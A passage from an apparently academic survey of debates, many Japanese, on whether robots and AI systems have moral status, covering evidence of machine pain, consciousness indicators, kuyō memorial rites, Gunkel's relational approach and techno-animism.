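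Kusano's objection concerns the fifth chapter, on social robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had criticised companion robots such as Sony's robot dog AIBO for deluding their users, and the psychologist Sherry Turkle had argued that they exploit social instincts that humans evolved for dealing with one another. The textbook replies that most owners are playing make-believe, as children do with stuffed toys. Even when owners really are deluded, it adds, a utilitarian could welcome the delusion if it makes people happy, as when parents tell their children about Santa Claus.

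Kusano accepts this reply for robots like AIBO but not for future robots that look human. A stuffed toy or a theme park creates its illusion in a limited setting, whereas people would respond emotionally to humanlike robots everywhere they went. Companies rich enough to run such robots could use data about people's reactions to keep getting better at manipulating them. Kusano compares releasing such robots without regulation to polluting the social environment in which humans evolved. The suggested remedies include banning the collection of data about people's emotions and requiring every robot to have a visible feature that shows it is a robot.

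The objection is about harm to humans, so it would hold even if no robot could ever feel. Kusano also observes that a robot could show emotion on its face without being governed by any emotion, which makes it harder to tell whether a machine is in pain.

### Evidence of pain

When a dog yelps and favours one paw, the simplest explanation is that it feels something like our pain. Dogs share ancestors with us and have similar nerves and brains, and nobody designed the yelp to convince an audience. But an engineer can produce the same yelp with a pressure sensor and a loudspeaker. Chatbots are an even harder case because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of pain, and could describe pain convincingly whether or not they felt any.

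John Danaher nevertheless proposes a behavioural test. Under his "ethical behaviourism", published in 2020, beings that behave in roughly equivalent ways should have the same moral status. A robot that matched a real dog in all the ways that matter would deserve to be treated like the dog. Inohara explains that, on this view, inner feelings may still be what ultimately matters, but only observable behaviour could justify believing in them. Inohara suggests that the test can be seen as Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument with a behaviourist method added.

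In *Could a Robot Feel Pain?* (2024), Amanda Sharkey rejects the test. Scientists who study pain in animals look at behaviour, but they also check, for example, whether the animal has a central nervous system and whether painkillers change how it acts. Robots meet few of these criteria, and Sharkey sees little reason to think that something without nerves or a living body could feel pain.

Sharkey is right that behaviour is not the only evidence. Two robots could yelp identically, but finding only a sensor and a loudspeaker inside one of them would still be relevant to whether it feels pain. The criteria are less useful for showing that no machine could ever feel, because scientists developed them for animals. For example, a painkiller that acts on nerves would have no effect on a computer even if the computer were in pain.

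In 1964, Hilary Putnam doubted that evidence could settle the matter. According to Inohara, Putnam thought that people must decide, rather than discover, whether a robot with the same psychological organisation as a human is conscious. They would have to decide whether to accept such robots into their linguistic community, and until then the claim that the robot is conscious would be neither true nor false. If Putnam is right, research could not establish step 3. The argument would also lose much of its force, because it depends on the pain of others being a fact that people must respect, whatever they would prefer to decide.

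Most recent research assumes that there is something to discover. *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, examines how a system works instead of what it says. It takes scientific theories of consciousness and derives from each the features that a conscious system should have. On one theory, for instance, information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so researchers can check whether an AI system contains anything similar. This avoids the problem of imitation, but the results are only as reliable as the theories, which conflict. The method also assumes that the right kind of processing could make a computer conscious, which Sharkey would dispute. Even a conscious system might find nothing pleasant or unpleasant, and then it would not be sentient in the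 sense that step 3 requires.

Others test whether an AI system's reports about itself are reliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model's internal processing, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about a fifth of trials. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model couldn't have got the answer by reading back its own text. Its reports therefore sometimes depend on its internal state. But a smoke detector's alarm also depends on its internal state, so the result is not evidence that the model feels anything.

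### Animals harmed by AI

The philosopher Masashi Takeshita works on both animals and machines. At a workshop in March 2025, according to Hokkaido University's programme, Takeshita spoke about agency and sentience in the moral status of robots and animals. In the abstract of a later talk, *AI 倫理における人間と人間以外の動物* (Humans and Other Animals in AI Ethics, 2026), Takeshita points out that AI harms other animals as well as humans. The "human-centred" approach that now dominates AI ethics may overlook these animals, so Takeshita wants the field to widen its view. Using the case for animals in this way requires no evidence about what machines feel, because the possible victims are animals.

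## Could machines count because of their relationship to us?

A relationship with a machine can give somebody a reason to treat it well, even if the machine feels nothing. It is much harder to show that the relationship gives the machine moral status, because an owner's tie to a robot doesn't oblige people who lack that tie to treat it well. Philosophers in Japan have discussed two versions of the idea. Iseda developed one for animals, an ethics based on kuyō, and the other comes from Western robot ethics.

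### Repaying a sacrifice

Iseda has the impression, from audiences at talks and lectures, that Western arguments for animals feel wrong to many Japanese people. Iseda accepts some of the blame as a lecturer, but suspects that the arguments rest on premises many Japanese people don't share.

Iseda's historical research pointed the same way. The summary of the 2007–2008 project in KAKEN, Japan's national grant database, describes a deep gulf between Western thinking about animals and the outlook expressed by *aigo*, the usual Japanese word for animal protection. *Aigo* combines "love" and "protect", so it includes a feeling, whereas "prevention of cruelty" refers only to conduct. Japan's first animal protection society took its name from the English phrase but soon adopted one containing *aigo*. Iseda also has a paper, based on English-language newspapers, on the "outside pressure" that produced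 the Meiji animal protection movement.

In Iseda's view, Japan has continued to adopt animal welfare rules mainly in response to such pressure. The article on animal welfare and kuyō, from 2014 or later, suggests that Japanese philosophers could instead develop an ethics that feels right to Japanese people and that Westerners could also respect.

Kuyō is a promising basis because it is so common. Almost every Japanese institution that experiments on animals holds a memorial for them. National universities do so, though they would normally avoid religious ceremonies, and so does a Christian university, despite the doctrine that animals have no souls. Mikako Kanaya's *動物供養の倫理を考える* (Thinking about the Ethics of Animal Kuyō, 2020) cites a survey of 127 laboratories and similar institutions. Of the 83 that replied, 73 held an official ceremony, and 35 of those ceremonies were not religious.

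Iseda proposes that people who benefit from an animal's sacrifice acquire a duty to repay it, whether or not the animal meant to help. The duty comes from the relationship, as in the ethics of care. Just as love moves a parent to look after a child, a feeling close to gratitude moves people to repay a sacrifice. Iseda distinguishes this feeling from gratitude because we thank those who help us voluntarily, and it would be odd for a robber to thank the victim. The distinction comes from a memorial service at the University of Guelph, where the organisers spoke of "gratefulness" instead.

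A dead mouse cannot receive anything, so people can repay it only by behaving better. At Akita University's 2014 ceremony, the speaker thanked the animals and made promises that amount to the three Rs, which here follow from respect for the dead. The speaker also promised to make the results public. Iseda connects this promise with the idea that a sacrifice should not go to waste, an idea that is rare in Western animal welfare.

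Kanaya extends the duty to the animal's lifetime. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that people are responsible for whatever depends on their power for its existence. A farmer has that power over a pig from the start, and has already decided that it will die for human benefit. The farmer therefore owes the pig decent treatment as well as a memorial. Kanaya assumes that people and farm animals are not equals, and leaves open whether people should use animals at all.

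### Five conditions

Iseda doesn't think that an ethic deserves respect merely because it belongs to a culture. A minority ethic has to meet five conditions to stand beside the mainstream one:

1. It respects basic interests that depend little on culture, such as human rights.
2. People can reconcile it with the important interests of other cultures.
3. It matters a great deal to its own culture.
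4. It is not merely convenient for the dominant group.
5. Its supporters have refined it and worked it out as a theory.

A "culture" that keeps girls out of school fails the first and fourth conditions, and one person's passing idea fails the third and fifth. Kuyō easily meets the third. But if it means that people may do anything to animals as long as they give thanks afterwards, it fails the first or the second. It also fails the fifth for now, and Iseda offers the theory of repayment as a start toward meeting it.

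The fourth condition is the most awkward. In a 1999 survey, about 70% of researchers and students who worked with laboratory animals felt guilty or reluctant about it, and 41% of those dealt with the feeling through kuyō. Ikuo Nakamura, who writes on Japanese religion, suspects that the rites mainly let individuals and companies carry on as before. Iseda accepts that kuyō can discourage reform as well as encourage it.

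The survey supports Nakamura only in part. Many people evidently use kuyō to cope with guilt, but they might not treat animals any better without it, since they could get used to the work. Comparing laboratories with and without ceremonies would help, but few Japanese laboratories go without one. Iseda ends by asking experimenters whether the idea of gratefulness makes sense to them, and admits that the project is pointless if it doesn't.

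### Needles, dolls and robots

Iseda says people also hold kuyō for plants, needles and dolls because these, like the animals, were sacrificed in their dealings with humans, either by losing their lives or by ending up as rubbish. By that reasoning, a worn-out robot vacuum cleaner seems to qualify for kuyō as well as a bent needle does, though Iseda doesn't mention robots in the article. This inference is attractive because it doesn't require us to find out whether a machine can feel.

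Some owners have already held such rites. In *AI·佛性·倫理* (AI, Buddha-Nature and Ethics), Shigeki Moro (2020), a scholar at Hanazono University, quotes a robot textbook by Kukita, Kanzaki and Sasaki that mentions "funerals" owners held for AIBO robot dogs nobody could repair any more. Kukita, Kanzaki and Sasaki add that in a society where people readily accept robots as moral patients, the question may hardly arise as an ethical problem. The funerals show how attached the owners were, but not that anyone had a duty to hold them. They also seem closer to the ethics of care than to Iseda's theory, since people mourn a companion out of love, not because they used it up.

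An owner who wanted to repay a vacuum cleaner might repair it instead of replacing it, or recycle its parts. Both are sensible, but neither benefits the vacuum cleaner. Needles have no interests, so the rites for them show that people can feel a duty *concerning* an object that is not a moral patient, and the same could be true of robots.

The needles also create a difficulty for the argument about animals. If sacrifice only means being used up, a mouse has no stronger claim than a needle. Iseda could reply that the mouse loses far more, which is surely right. But then the mouse's interests determine how much people owe it, and the relationship determines only which people have that obligation.

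Another comparison puts AI systems closer to animals than to needles. The sociologist Shin'ichirō Inaba distinguishes periods by what people typically owned, first livestock and crops, then lifeless goods, then information. AI systems are in some ways a return to livestock, because they act with some independence and behave in ways their owners don't understand. Asa Ito presented Inaba's idea in a 2023 talk, *AI時代の自律と依存* (Autonomy and Dependence in the Age of AI). She concludes that people should think of "keeping" an AI system, as they keep animals, and that keepers come to depend on what they keep. Together with Kanaya's account of the farmer, this might suggest that owners have duties to their AI systems. Neither Inaba nor Ito draws that conclusion in the talk, and it would need the further premise that an AI system can fare well or badly in its owner's hands, as a pig can.

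### Treatment before properties

The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh apply a relational approach directly to robots. Gunkel argues that we respond to a robot before we know much about it, for instance by thanking a voice assistant, and only afterwards look for properties that justify the response. This reverses the usual assumption that we must find out what something is before deciding how to treat it. Coeckelbergh calls this change of perspective the "relational turn".

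Hayate Shimizu (2025) explains Gunkel's reasons in a long review essay, *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* (Is a Robot a Person, a Thing or Something Else?). Western law has divided the world into persons and things since Roman times, and has often classed slaves and women as things. Gunkel thinks there are three problems with looking for the property that makes something a person. Nobody agrees on the property, nobody can reliably detect it in others, and whoever has the power to choose it can choose to exclude people. Lawmakers have assigned legal status without settling the question. Companies are already legal persons, and a Pennsylvania law in force since 2020 classes delivery robots as pedestrians. That is useful for regulating pavements, but it doesn't mean that people can wrong a delivery robot.

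Gunkel borrows the reversal from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we are responsible to another person before we know anything about them. Unlike Levinas, Gunkel allows that the other might be a robot.

Critics such as Vincent Müller and Kęstutis Mosakas object that if relationships determine moral status, no moral standards remain. Gunkel replies that people always create and revise their moral standards within a culture, which doesn't mean they have none. This reply is too weak to deal with factory farming. Farmers treat caged hens as things, and if moral status depended on how we treat animals, there would be little basis for objecting. Animal ethics began with the argument that such treatment ignores an important fact about the hens, that they suffer.

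Henrik Skaug Sætra objects instead that our relationships depend on properties. People bond with a robot that talks and moves, but not usually with a brick. Gunkel accepts this but insists that in moral judgement the relationship first settles how we treat something, and we cite its properties only afterwards to justify that treatment.

Shimizu mainly asks whether Gunkel is describing how people make moral judgements or recommending a way to make them. Gunkel presents the approach as a description. But saying that something has moral status normally implies that *everyone* should consider it, so readers will understandably take the approach as a recommendation. Shimizu suggests leaving out the concept of moral status. On this view, when a robot matters to me, I face a special demand that applies to me alone and neither competes with universal duties nor ranks above or below them.

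Shimizu then raises a case that tests this suggestion, in which you would rather save a familiar robot than a stranger's life, although you believe that the stranger can feel and the robot can't. Shimizu leaves open how the two judgements are related, but here they compete because you can save only one. If you're right that the robot can't feel, you should save the stranger, because the robot wouldn't be hurt, even though losing it may hurt you.

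### The missing third party

Tatsuya Tachibana argued in a 2023 talk that Gunkel cannot use Levinas the way he wants to. He made two main criticisms in the talk, *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点* (Granting Moral Status to Non-Humans on the Basis of Relationships, and Its Difficulties).

For Levinas, the other person who makes a claim on me is hungry and vulnerable. The claim therefore depends on the other's properties, which Gunkel hoped to avoid. Engineers could try to build a robot with these properties, but if they succeeded, they would add to the number of beings that can suffer.

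The other criticism is that Gunkel discusses only the pair in the relationship and leaves out everyone else. Suppose a woman grows attached to a pet robot and feels responsible for it. This alone doesn't give the robot moral status, since status in a society requires other people to recognise it too. She also has responsibilities to those people, so if the robot and a neighbour came into conflict, she would have to compare their claims. Levinas saw this problem and called the comparison justice, though scholars disagree about whether he explained how responsibility to one person leads to it. Tachibana's point about other people would hold even if Gunkel had never cited Levinas.

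Tachibana is also unsure that animal ethicists reason the way Coeckelbergh describes. On his account, they argue that a certain property is enough for moral status, that every member of a class has that property, and that an individual in the class therefore has moral status. But the argument from marginal cases depends on what particular individuals can do, regardless of their class.

Naomi Nemura is more sympathetic to the relational view. In *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* (Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?), Nemura argues that the categories of moral agent and moral patient arise from interactions, and that any boundary should be provisional. Unlike the robot textbook, Nemura thinks the need to treat robots as patients is already emerging, because robots increasingly communicate with us. But by that standard, a popular chatbot might have a better claim to be treated as a patient than a hen in a closed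 shed, which interacts with hardly anyone.

### Do robots have a spirit in Japan?

Gunkel also cites Japanese ideas about life as an alternative to the Western division between persons and things. Many people go further and say that Japanese tradition readily grants robots a spirit, a view known as techno-animism. Makoto Kureha criticized this view in 2021 and defended the criticism in a 2023 paper directed at Yūko Takahashi. Takahashi (2025) quotes both papers at length in a reply, *「人と人以外との倫理」をめぐって* (On "Ethics between Humans and Non-Humans").

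According to Takahashi, Kureha examined three claims: that Japanese people have an unusually animistic and friendly attitude to artefacts, that this attitude comes from tradition, and that it suits a future society of humans and machines. Kureha found partial evidence that the attitude is animistic, but no good evidence that it is especially friendly, and doubted the other two claims. Kureha also argues that promoting techno-animism could distract people from real problems with robots, and wants an "evidence-based robot ethics" instead.

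Takahashi objects that evidence about what people believe can't show what they ought to do. She says the enthusiasts make the same mistake when they infer that animism is good from the claim that Japan is animistic. Takahashi thinks animism survives in Japan, but denies that it creates duties. She argues that if humans, dogs, robots, dandelions and Mars are all on the same level, nothing follows about who should protect whom.

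Takahashi is right that surveys cannot establish duties, but Kureha can still use evidence to weaken the enthusiasts' case, because it relies on factual claims about Japanese attitudes and history. Kureha has since used this evidence-based approach to study harm to people. Kureha's 2024 paper, *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題* (The Problem of Stereotypes and Prejudice about Robot Users), warns against the spreading assumption that anyone who uses a social robot must be lonely.

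Moro is equally cautious about the appeal to Buddhism. The roboticist Masahiro Mori holds that robots, like everything else, have Buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. He argues that because only humans have delusions, humans should respect robots and learn from them. Moro replies that, on this view, respecting robots serves human self-improvement, and that Mori's reasoning applies just as well to stones.

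A related doctrine says that even grasses and trees can become Buddhas. The philosopher Takeshi Umehara traced it to Japan's prehistoric animism, but Moro says it took shape in Buddhist thought between India and East Asia, and regards the animist origin story as a modern invented tradition. Like Umehara, Iseda gives native Japanese religion a role, suggesting that the belief in universal Buddha-nature developed in Japan under Shinto influence. If Moro is right, Iseda's history needs revising, but the ethics of kuyō can still hold, because his third condition concerns how much a value matters to a culture, not how old it is.

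Moro doesn't rule out that AI systems could matter morally. Older Buddhist texts distinguish living beings by whether they have consciousness, and Moro thinks a computer might acquire it. But this depends on what the computer is like, not on how anyone feels about it.

### Those with no tie to us

Iseda admits that relational ethics is hard to reconcile with human rights. We must respect a stranger's rights whatever our relationship, but if duties come only from relationships, the stranger may not matter at all. Kanaya says more bluntly that relational ethics, on its own, would permit us to do anything to strangers.

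The same difficulty arises with two identical robots, one that has lived with a family for ten years and one that has never left the warehouse. If both can feel pain, it would be absurd to say that people may torture the second because nobody has a relationship with it. If neither can feel anything, the family still has its own reasons to care for the first, and it seems right that nobody owes the second anything.

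The tie that matters in the ethics of kuyō covers more cases than affection does. Someone who eats eggs has benefited from hens they will never meet, and should be grateful to them. An office worker who finds a chatbot irritating has still benefited from it. But the tie doesn't cover a stray dog that has never served anyone, or the robot in the warehouse.

Iseda describes two solutions that supporters of care ethics have tried. One is to extend care to people with whom we have no direct connection, which turns it into a universal ethics. The other is to combine it with ordinary human rights. The second would preserve more of kuyō. Any being that can suffer would have a basic claim against everyone, and those who benefit from its sacrifice would owe it something more. A laboratory mouse would have both kinds of claim. Iseda hasn't applied this to machines. If a hospital retired a robot that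 felt nothing, the nurses might have good reasons to hold a ceremony for it, but they wouldn't wrong the robot if they didn't.
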